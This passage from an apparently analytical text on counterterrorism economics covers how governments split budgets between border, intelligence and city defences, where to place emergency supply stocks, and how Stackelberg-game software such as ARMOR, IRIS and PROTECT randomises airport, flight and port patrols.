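In the models so far, money spent in one city does nothing for the others. A government can also pay for border control, intelligence and raids on terrorist groups, which may stop an attack whichever city the attacker chose. It can also stock medicines and equipment to send to any city after an attack. This spending doesn't push attacks from one city to another, and it doesn't require the defender to guess which city the attacker prefers. But a million dollars spent on the border probably does less for New York than a million spent in New York. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, point out that officials may find it fairly easy to choose which targets to harden, but harder to compare the benefit of hardening them with the benefit of reducing the chance that someone smuggles a weapon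 across the border.

### Dividing the budget between the border and the cities

In the 2007 paper on limited resources, Powell lets the defender spend some of the budget on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. The basic game can include this option with one more term. The formulas and numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Powell.

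Suppose the defender spends b on shared protection and divides the rest, C − b, among the cities. An attacker gets past the shared protection with probability exp(−μ b), where μ is its cost-effectiveness. An attack on city i then causes an expected loss of

v_i exp(−λ c_i) exp(−μ b)

The last factor is the same for every city, so shared spending leaves the attacker's ranking of the cities unchanged. The defender still equalises the losses in the m cities it protects. To lower that common loss, it has to split each extra million among all m of them, which cuts the loss by a proportion of about λ/m. A million of shared protection cuts it by about μ. At the best split the two are equal:

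λ/m = μ

Since m is a whole number, λ/m rarely equals μ. The defender protects more cities as long as λ/m is above μ. When protecting one more city would bring λ/m below μ, all the remaining money should go to shared protection.

In the example with cities worth 100 and 50, a budget of 20 million and λ at 0.05, suppose that μ is 0.03. The first 13.9 million goes to city A, which makes it as attractive a target as B. After that, each million spent on the cities would have to be split between both and would cut the loss by about 2.5 percent, compared with 3 percent for shared protection. The remaining 6.1 million therefore goes to shared protection, and B gets no money of its own. The expected loss is 41.6, compared with 42.9 from protecting the cities alone. With a budget of 60 million, the loss is 12.5 instead of 15.8.

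Shared protection has a bigger advantage when more cities need protection. In the 47-city game with λ at 0.01, the best split protected six cities, so shared protection is worth buying if it is more than a sixth as effective per dollar as protection in one city. If μ is 0.004, the defender should spend $198 million on New York, $70 million on Chicago and the other $407 million on shared protection. This reduces the worst loss from $20.8 million to $11.2 million.

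These results assume that every attacker must get past the shared protection, but border control does not stop attackers who already live in the country. If half the attackers already live there and choose cities the same way as the others, the split with $407 million for the border leaves an expected loss of $34 million. The best plan in that case spends only about $5 million on the border. Intelligence can also uncover domestic plots, so a government that faces mostly home-grown attackers has more reason to spend on intelligence than on the border.

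The attacker may also spend money to get through. In *Individual versus overarching protection and attack of assets*, Hausken (2014) studies a contest in which an attacker must defeat both the shared layer and the target's own protection. Under fairly general conditions, the defender prefers two layers, while the attacker prefers one.

Governments can help protect every city at once by capturing terrorists, destroying their camps or rewarding peaceful behaviour. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe such rewards as making nonviolence relatively cheaper. *Countering Terror Cells* (Bhan and Kabiraj, 2018) compares guarding targets with going after the cell that threatens them. If the cell doesn't know which targets are valuable, the government should put more into offence when the cell can see which targets are protected than when it can't. This is presumably because a cell that can see the guards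 can choose an unguarded target.

Bhan and Kabiraj also find that the cell can do the least damage when it sees neither the protection nor the value of the targets, and the most when it sees both. This is consistent with Bier's finding that a public allocation works better than a secret one, because the attacker in Bier's model always knows which target it prefers.

### Emergency supplies for whichever city the attacker chooses

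Emergency response is shared protection that reduces harm after an attack. Berman and Gavious (2006), in *Location of terror response facilities*, study where a state should put its stocks of medicines and equipment if the attacker will see the locations before choosing a city. They consider attacks such as an anthrax release, and cite an estimate that one kilogram could cause about 60,000 casualties in a large city even if the health system responded as planned.

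In their model, an attack on a city costs the state

(a × distance + g) × population

and gives the attacker a gain of

(distance + h) × population

The distance from the city to the nearest facility stands for the delay before help arrives. The number a measures how much the state minds delay, while g and h represent the harm that occurs no matter how quickly help comes. The attacker strikes the city where it gains the most, and the state chooses facility locations anticipating this.

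In one example, three cities have weights of 15, 20 and 11 in place of populations, and the state can build two facilities. It should build them in the two largest cities, even though the attacker will then strike the smallest, because the state's loss is 231, compared with 240 or 320 under the other two plans.

Their case study covers 20 of the largest US metropolitan areas, using 2000 census populations and the distances between the areas. They solved it for one to four facilities and many values of a, g and h. The table shows one case in which delay causes all the harm and another in which each attack also causes a fixed harm equal to that of a 250-mile delay.

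| Number of facilities | Locations if only delay matters | City attacked | Locations with a fixed harm | City attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minneapolis | Los Angeles | Minneapolis | Los Angeles |
| 2 | Washington, Phoenix | Los Angeles | Philadelphia, San Diego | Chicago |
| 3 | Los Angeles, Philadelphia, St. Louis | Miami | New York, Los Angeles, St. Louis | New York |
| 4 | New York, Los Angeles, Atlanta, St. Louis | Seattle | New York, Los Angeles, St. Louis, Tampa | New York |

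A single facility goes to Minneapolis, which has only three million people, because it is close enough to New York to make Los Angeles the better target. If only delay matters, the second facility cuts the loss by 76 percent, the third by 34 percent and the fourth by 15 percent. If the loss also includes the fixed harm, the second cuts it by 71 percent and the third by 37 percent, but the fourth doesn't reduce it. By then the attacker strikes New York, which already has a facility, and more facilities can't reduce the fixed harm there. Berman and Gavious had no figures for the cost of a facility, so they don't say how many the state should build.

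They also tested how much the solution depends on city populations by giving all 20 areas the population of New York, then of Houston, then of Tampa. The attacker always chose Seattle, and only one facility moved each time, so they concluded that the solution is not very sensitive to population. But in this model, multiplying every population by the same number can't change which plan is best, so the moves must have been between equally good plans. The test therefore doesn't show how errors in the relative sizes of cities would affect the solution. Those errors could matter, since the attacker chose New York under the same settings with the real populations.

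Berman and Gavious assume that each facility holds enough for any city. In *A Game Theoretical Model for Location of Terror Response Facilities*, Meng, Kang and colleagues (2013) instead assume that the state divides a fixed stock equally among its facilities. If the nearest facility runs out, supplies come from the next nearest, and so on. In their three-city example, the cities would need 16, 10 and 21 units after an attack, and the state has 24. The loss is 96 with one facility, 54 with two and 88 with three. With three, each facility holds only 8 units, so most of what the largest city needs must come from elsewhere.

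When the model was applied to the 19 districts of Shanghai, with needs proportional to population, the best number of facilities was 7 for a total stock of 200, 10 for 750 and 13 for 1,300. With the largest stock, 9 facilities did about as well as 18, and both did much worse than 13. A government with limited vaccine can therefore have too many depots, which is impossible in the model with unlimited stocks.

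Berman and Gavious also let the state spend on prevention, through intelligence and security that lower the chance of success in every city. This doesn't affect the attacker's choice of city, so the state can choose the locations first and then decide how much prevention to buy. If L is the loss from a successful attack on the chosen city, and P(b) is the probability of success when the state spends b, the best amount satisfies

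−P′(b) × L = 1

The state should spend on prevention until the last dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Suppose spending b million dollars multiplies the expected loss by P(b) = exp(−μb), where μ is 0.004 per million dollars. If the expected loss without prevention is $1 billion, the state should spend $347 million, and if it is $2 billion, the state should spend $520 million. In both cases the expected loss falls to $250 million, which is 1/μ. If the expected loss is below $250 million without prevention, the state should spend nothing.

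### Why governments may prefer defences that voters can see

A government that knows all this may still spend too little on shared protection because, as in Bueno de Mesquita's model, voters can't see most of it. They can see a metal detector or a police robot, but after a year without attacks they can't tell whether an intelligence agency stopped three plots or had none to stop.

In the 47-city example with μ at 0.004, a government that spent the whole $675 million in the cities would raise the worst loss from $11.2 million to $20.8 million, but it could announce grants to six cities instead of two. Voters can also see some shared protection, such as border guards, so political pressure might favour the border over intelligence, even where most attackers are home-grown.

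Visible security may not reassure people either. *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* (Mueller 2010) cites a preliminary study in which armed guards, high walls and barbed wire made people feel safer when the purpose was to stop crime, but tense and fearful when it was to stop terrorism, apparently because they suggested that the place was a target. If voters react this way, a government gains less from visible measures than the model assumes. Mueller also reports that about 34 percent of US homeland security spending went to making targets less vulnerable. That figure alone can't show overspending, because nobody knows what share would give the most security. A better test would be whether the share spent on visible measures rises as elections approach.

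### Whether guarding particular targets is worth the money

Mueller argues that protecting individual targets with guards, barriers, screening and cameras is seldom worth the cost, however well the government divides the money. He leaves aside policing and emergency response, which he thinks need a similar analysis of their own.

He argues that terrorists have almost no chance of attacking any particular target, because the United States has about five million commercial buildings and 590,000 highway overpasses. Terrorists are also few and often inept. One man who planned to bomb a shopping mall in Rockford, Illinois, traded two used stereo speakers to an informant for a fake handgun and four fake grenades. Outside war zones, al-Qaeda and its imitators had killed some 200 to 300 people a year worldwide since 2001. Home-grown attackers often pick targets near where they live, which makes their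 choices nearly impossible to predict.

An attacker who finds one target well guarded can choose another. The US government listed about 200 important bridges to protect, but a terrorist who wanted to destroy a bridge could attack one that wasn't on the list, or an overpass where the damage might be worse. Mueller therefore thinks officials should compare any protective measure with a "null case", in which they spend nothing in advance and use the savings to rebuild and compensate victims if an attack comes.

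Mueller claims that attackers choose targets almost at random and also that they move away from guarded ones. These claims are hard to reconcile, because guards won't divert an attacker who ignores them. But either claim supports his conclusion when the targets are numerous and alike. Suppose a million dollars made one overpass completely safe. The 2004 UASI budget would then protect 675 overpasses, about a tenth of 1 percent of them. That would cut the danger from an attacker who chose at random by a tenth of 1 percent, and would not reduce the danger from one who avoided guarded overpasses.

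Modellers reply that targets are not alike. Mathews and Lowenberg summarise earlier work showing that a state gains by moving first because it can lead terrorists to attack more vulnerable but less valuable targets. In the basic two-city game, spending $13.9 million on A leaves the people of B worse off but cuts the country's expected loss from 100 to 50, even if the attack still takes place.

This reply works when one target is worth much more than the next, as New York is in RAND's figures. Mueller similarly allows that protection may make sense for nuclear plants, major ports, a few national symbols and perhaps airliners, where an attack could do very great damage and the government can often protect every target of that kind.

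A city, though, contains many targets. If New York had 1,000 equally attractive buildings, and λ were as high as 1 per million dollars at each building, λ for the city would be only 0.001, because the money would have to be spread across them all. At that value, the 2004 budget could not make New York a less attractive target than Chicago. The London Underground is a discouraging example for large open systems. Two weeks after the bombings of July 7, 2005, with security much tighter, another group got bombs onto the trains. The bombs failed to explode only because the bombers had built them badly.

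There is little evidence on what happens when attackers switch targets. Some suicide bombers in Israel found shopping malls well guarded and blew themselves up in the street instead. Israeli officials claim that fewer people died as a result, but Mueller notes that crowds are often denser on a pavement than inside a mall. Comparing casualties from street and mall bombings of similar size could help settle this. Interviews with captured plotters, and court records of the targets they considered and rejected, could show how often guards divert attackers and how much less valuable their second choices are.

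Even a successful diversion may cost more than it saves. The likelihood of an attack affects how large the budget should be, but not how best to divide a fixed budget. In the two-city game, the $13.9 million spent on A saves $50 million if an attack is certain. If the protection lasts one year, it pays for itself only when the chance of an attack that year is above 28 percent.

Mathews and Lowenberg report an estimate by Sandler, Arce and Enders that the extra counterterrorism spending after September 11 brought five to eight cents of benefit per dollar. Mueller and Mark Stewart estimated that increased US homeland security spending cost between $63 million and $630 million per life saved, while regulators commonly accept about $7.5 million. Mueller also cites an estimate that delays from tighter airport screening cause 400 or more extra road deaths a year because they lead people to drive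 instead of fly.

RAND's figures are more favorable to the grants. RAND estimated 458 expected deaths a year from terrorism in the eight urban areas with the highest totals, more than Mueller's figure for the whole world. If λ is 0.01 and attackers don't react, the $240 million that these areas received in 2004 would save about 154 lives over a year, for $1.6 million each. The grants would still meet the $7.5 million standard if the danger were only about a fifth of RAND's estimate. If λ is 0.001, they would cost about $13 million per life and fail the standard even if RAND were right.

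Much of the disagreement about deaths is over how often very large attacks happen. RAND's 304 expected deaths a year in New York equal one September 11-scale attack every ten years. At a fifth of that risk, there would be one about every fifty years. The GTD covers about fifty years and contains one such attack in the United States, which is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from one every nine years to one every two thousand.

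## Randomised patrols at airports, on flights and in ports

A police force with six bomb-sniffing dogs and eight airport terminals has to leave some terminals uncovered, and if it always leaves the same ones, attackers will eventually notice. Three US security agencies have used Stackelberg games to decide how often to cover each place, and software then draws the schedule at random. The computer scientist Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California led the work on all three systems. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes ARMOR and IRIS, and *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) describes PROTECT.

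| System | Agency | What it schedules | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | Vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and dog patrols in its eight terminals | August 2007 |
| IRIS | Federal Air Marshal Service | Air marshals on international flights | October 2009, as a pilot |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Boat patrols, including start times, areas to visit and what to do in each | April 2011, in Boston |

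New York began using PROTECT in early 2012, and the Coast Guard then extended it to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, June 2016) reported that the Los Angeles airport, the Coast Guard and the air marshals were using such systems. It is unclear whether they still do.

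### One guard and two targets

Unlike a grant, a checkpoint cannot be divided into arbitrary amounts, so the defender has a fixed number of guards and chooses the probability that each target has one. These probabilities cannot add up to more than the number of guards. Each target has four payoffs in place of the cost-effectiveness parameter λ, one for each player if the target is covered and one for each if it is not. As in the patrol games mentioned earlier, the attacker knows the probabilities but not where the guards will be on the day.

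Shieh and colleagues give this example of the payoffs:

| | Defender, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 5 | −3 | −4 | 4 |
| Target 2 | 10 | −7 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose the defender has one guard, who is at target 1 with probability x and otherwise at target 2. The attacker's expected payoff is then 4 − 8x from striking target 1 and −1 + 3x from striking target 2. The defender's expected payoff is 8x − 3 if the attacker strikes target 1 and 10 − 17x if the attacker strikes target 2.

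| Chance that the guard is at target 1 | Attacker's payoff at target 1 | Attacker's payoff at target 2 | Attacker's choice | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | −1 | Target 1 | −3 |
| 100% | −4 | 2 | Target 2 | −7 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | Target 2 | 1.5 |
| 46% | 0.32 | 0.38 | Target 2 | 2.2 |
| 45% | 0.40 | 0.35 | Target 1 | 0.6 |

The defender loses by always guarding the same target. The attacker is indifferent between the two targets when 4 − 8x = −1 + 3x, which gives x = 5/11, or about 45.5 percent. The defender does best just above that point, where the attacker strikes target 2 and meets the guard slightly more often than not. The defender's payoff is positive because this game values catching an attacker above having no attack, whereas in the grant models the defender can only lose.

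If the two sides moved at the same time, the defender would still choose 5/11, the attacker would strike target 1 with 68 percent probability, and the defender's average payoff would be about 1.2. The police can therefore use the same plan whether or not attackers are watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves this for any game with a single attack in which a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover only part of it. Airport checkpoints meet this condition, but air marshals do not, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. In simulated games that broke the condition, the best plan was almost always the same whether or not attackers were watching.

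The defender's gain from moving first is more fragile because it depends on attackers accurately estimating how often target 1 is guarded. An attacker who watched the guard for 100 days would know that probability only to within about ten percentage points. If the true probability were 46 percent, nearly half of these attackers would see a frequency below 45.5 percent and strike target 1, cutting the defender's average payoff from 2.2 to about 1.5. Undercover air marshals are even harder to observe.

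The example also assumes that the game ends after one attack. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game*, study an attacker who strikes repeatedly and destroys a target whenever an attack succeeds. The attacker gains nothing more from a destroyed target, so one who values future attacks enough may prefer to strike a guarded target, which will probably survive. Guarding a target can then attract an attack, and the defender may do best to leave some guards idle. This could matter in a long campaign against a few valuable sites, but probably not for a group planning one attack on an airport.

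### From two targets to thousands of flights

There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten marshals on 100 flights. Because the payoffs depend only on whether the attacked flight has a marshal, the software can work with 100 probabilities, one for each flight, instead of comparing every placement. The probabilities must be achievable with tours that return each marshal to the city where they began and include no overlapping flights. Once the software has found the best probabilities, it draws a random schedule that covers each flight with its probability.

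Someone still has to supply the payoffs, and in a test on one week of flights IRIS would have needed 10,284 of them, four for each of 2,571 flights. Jain and colleagues instead asked officials to rate attributes that many flights share, which took 114 numbers regardless of how many flights there were. They based the ratings on threat, vulnerability and consequence, following the RAND report that supplied the loss figures for the 47 cities. The exact calculation is confidential. If a flight's value already includes an estimate of how likely terrorists are to choose it, the game counts terrorists' preferences twice, as happened with RAND's city figures.

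The Coast Guard chose Boston for the first trial of PROTECT because the port has fairly simple geography, according to Defense Media Network. An early version sent boats from one target to the next, which required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and crews felt micromanaged. The designers then grouped the targets into nine areas and let a patrol do a shorter or a longer task in each. A longer task is more likely to catch an attacker. If a task catches an attacker half the time, and the defender's payoff is 150 for a catch and −50 for a miss, the expected payoff is 50. Contracted risk analysts set the payoffs from the likely economic damage, injuries and deaths.

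### Where attack types come in

In all three systems the attacker chooses a target but not a method. The type of attack enters the model only through the payoffs, which reflect how much damage an attack on that target might do. The dog patrols at Los Angeles airport protect mainly against bombing, and a model without a choice of method can't show whether attackers would switch to another type of attack.

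ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and a given probability. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with a 20 percent chance of a well-financed professional and an 80 percent chance of an amateur. In the two-target example, suppose the amateur has the payoffs in the table and the professional strikes target 2 however well the police guard it. With a 20 percent chance of a professional, the guard should still be at target 1 with probability 5/11, because the amateur will then attack target 2 as well. If the chance of a professional is above about 41 percent, the guard should always be at target 2, even though amateurs will then strike target 1 unopposed.

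GUARDS, a fourth system from the same group, comes closer to a model with attack types. In 2012, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, was evaluating it for choosing among hundreds of security activities against many kinds of threat.

### Simulations and laboratory tests

Jain and colleagues used ARMOR's real payoffs for dog patrols in four simulated games. Three dog teams on the game's schedule gave the police an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams that covered every terminal equally gave −1.47. In the largest test for flights, which used invented payoffs, equal coverage did 81 percent as well as the game's schedule. With equal numbers of guards, the game's schedule has to score higher, as Zhang and Zhuang's split did. The higher payoff from three dog teams than from six was not guaranteed, but it depends on the police's payoffs being right.

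Equal coverage is also an easy baseline to beat, since terminals differ greatly in value. The simulations didn't include a schedule that covers each target in proportion to its value. That would have been a harder test, judging by how well the same rule did in the 47-city game.

The comparison with the airport's old methods is more informative. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day in a repeating sequence, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010). Jain and colleagues simulated attackers who looked for patterns for up to 100 days. These attackers could predict such a sequence, and could also exploit a random schedule that never put the checkpoint on the same road two days running. ARMOR's schedule did better than both.

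Taylor and colleagues also tested how much ARMOR's results depend on its assumptions. When they made every loss from a successful attack four times as large, the best plans for one and three checkpoints did not change. It also made little difference to the dog patrols whether an attacker who was indifferent between targets chose the best one for the police, the worst one or one at random.

For Boston, Shieh and colleagues compared a plan designed for an attacker who makes mistakes, modelled with quantal response, with one designed for a perfect attacker. Coast Guard experts ruled out both random and perfect attackers, and the designers set the precision at 1.5. The plan for an imperfect attacker did better across the range of precision the experts thought plausible, and at every level tested when patrols strayed from the schedule.

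In the basic game with exponential defence, planning for mistakes changed nothing when the two sides' payoffs were exact opposites. The payoffs in the Boston game are also exact opposites, but planning for mistakes does make a difference there because payoffs change in a straight line with coverage. Extra coverage is therefore worth most where the gap between the covered and uncovered payoffs is widest, which may not be where the remaining loss is largest.

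Taylor and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which people played pirates-and-treasure games modelled on an attack on an airport terminal, and earned more if they attacked well. Some players could see the defender's probabilities, some saw them imperfectly and some couldn't see them at all. ARMOR's schedules beat equal coverage in every condition, often by a wide margin. Schedules that exploited people's habits did even better against some players, but a defender can't assume that terrorists share those habits.

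### Mock attackers and records before and after

The Coast Guard formed a team to assess the port of Boston from the viewpoint of attackers linked to al-Qaeda. The team concluded that the patrols deterred attackers better after PROTECT was introduced than before, but Shieh and colleagues give no figures. The team had also advised the boat crews on how to patrol, so it was partly judging its own work. At Los Angeles, Taylor and colleagues considered live mock attacks too costly and risky. For safety, some guards would have to know about an exercise in advance, which would make it less realistic.

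The best evidence from Boston is about how the patrols changed. Before PROTECT, the Coast Guard patrolled heavily on one day of the week and lightly on another, and did not consistently visit the more valuable areas more often. Afterwards, the quiet day disappeared and the valuable areas got more visits all week. Crews also began to report illegal activity in the port, without extra boats or staff, though the new guidance may explain part of that.

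Airport police found 30 drug offences at checkpoints in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. But a larger budget had also allowed them to run several checkpoints at once, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from ARMOR's schedule. Taylor and colleagues take seven gun discoveries in January 2009 as a sign that checkpoints were catching potential attackers, but nothing in the list of discoveries suggests that any of the drivers planned an attack.

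Experts viewed ARMOR favourably, but not all of them were independent. Erroll Southers, an assistant chief of the airport police, told a congressional committee that the airport was safer, partly because of ARMOR. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Software enlisted in airport security*, Southers was also associate director of the university's homeland security centre and had brought the research to the airport's attention.

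### Why nobody can count the prevented attacks

To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how many attacks the patrols prevented. Jain and colleagues considered switching between the old and new schedules every few months, but decided against it because everything else that affects security would have had to stay constant, and attackers would behave differently when watching a changing policy than when watching a settled one. Taylor and colleagues add that switching off a protective system to test it is probably unethical.

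Attacks are also too rare for researchers to judge a schedule by counting them. Suppose terrorists attacked an airport once every ten years on average, and a new schedule halved that rate. The chance of a decade without an attack would be 37 percent under the old schedule and 61 percent under the new one, so a decade without an attack would be weak evidence that the new schedule was better.

Even a clear fall in attacks at one airport might mean that attackers had moved to other targets. Taylor and colleagues count an attacker who goes elsewhere as a success, because the airport police's job is to protect the airport. A national government would have to subtract the harm done at the other target. As a more modest check, Taylor and colleagues suggest seeing whether the police caught more suspects at checkpoints after they began using ARMOR, while catching no more than before by other methods.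 The police consider those statistics too sensitive to release.

### Why agencies adopted schedules but not grant models

Three agencies used a game to draw up their schedules, whereas FEMA's published formula has no attacker who responds to defences. The difference probably came from the agencies' needs. People are bad at behaving randomly and schedulers wanted help with it, but officials who divide grants don't need randomness. The TSA itself asked for software based on game theory to randomise its security measures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA Seeks Risk-Based Randomization Software*. A lack of field evidence can't explain the difference, since there was hardly any for patrols either.

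A patrol schedule was also cheap to try and easy to reverse. The researchers adapted ARMOR at no cost to the city, using money from a DHS-funded research centre. They showed it to the police in July 2007, and the police were using it by August, according to Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008). Officers could force or forbid particular checkpoints, although they rarely changed the results. A grant formula is harder to try or reverse because it takes a year to apply and cities plan their budgets around it.

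Users still had to trust the results. Coast Guard staff noticed that in 60 days PROTECT had scheduled no patrols to start at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., and asked whether the program was broken. If 60 patrols each started at an hour picked uniformly at random, about two of the 24 hours would go unused on average.

Changing a grant formula is also politically harder than changing a patrol schedule. A new patrol schedule moves only an agency's own staff, and outsiders don't see which terminal has fewer dog teams. A grant formula must use the factors Congress listed, and every city can see its share. When λ is low, the 47-city game gives most areas nothing, and their members of Congress could object.

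Agencies can also supply the information for patrol games more easily. The air marshals already thought in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and IRIS converted their ratings into the game's payoffs. FEMA could do the same with its city scores, but it would then need to estimate how much each extra dollar would improve safety. A patrol scheduler needs to know only how likely a guard is to stop an attack at their post.
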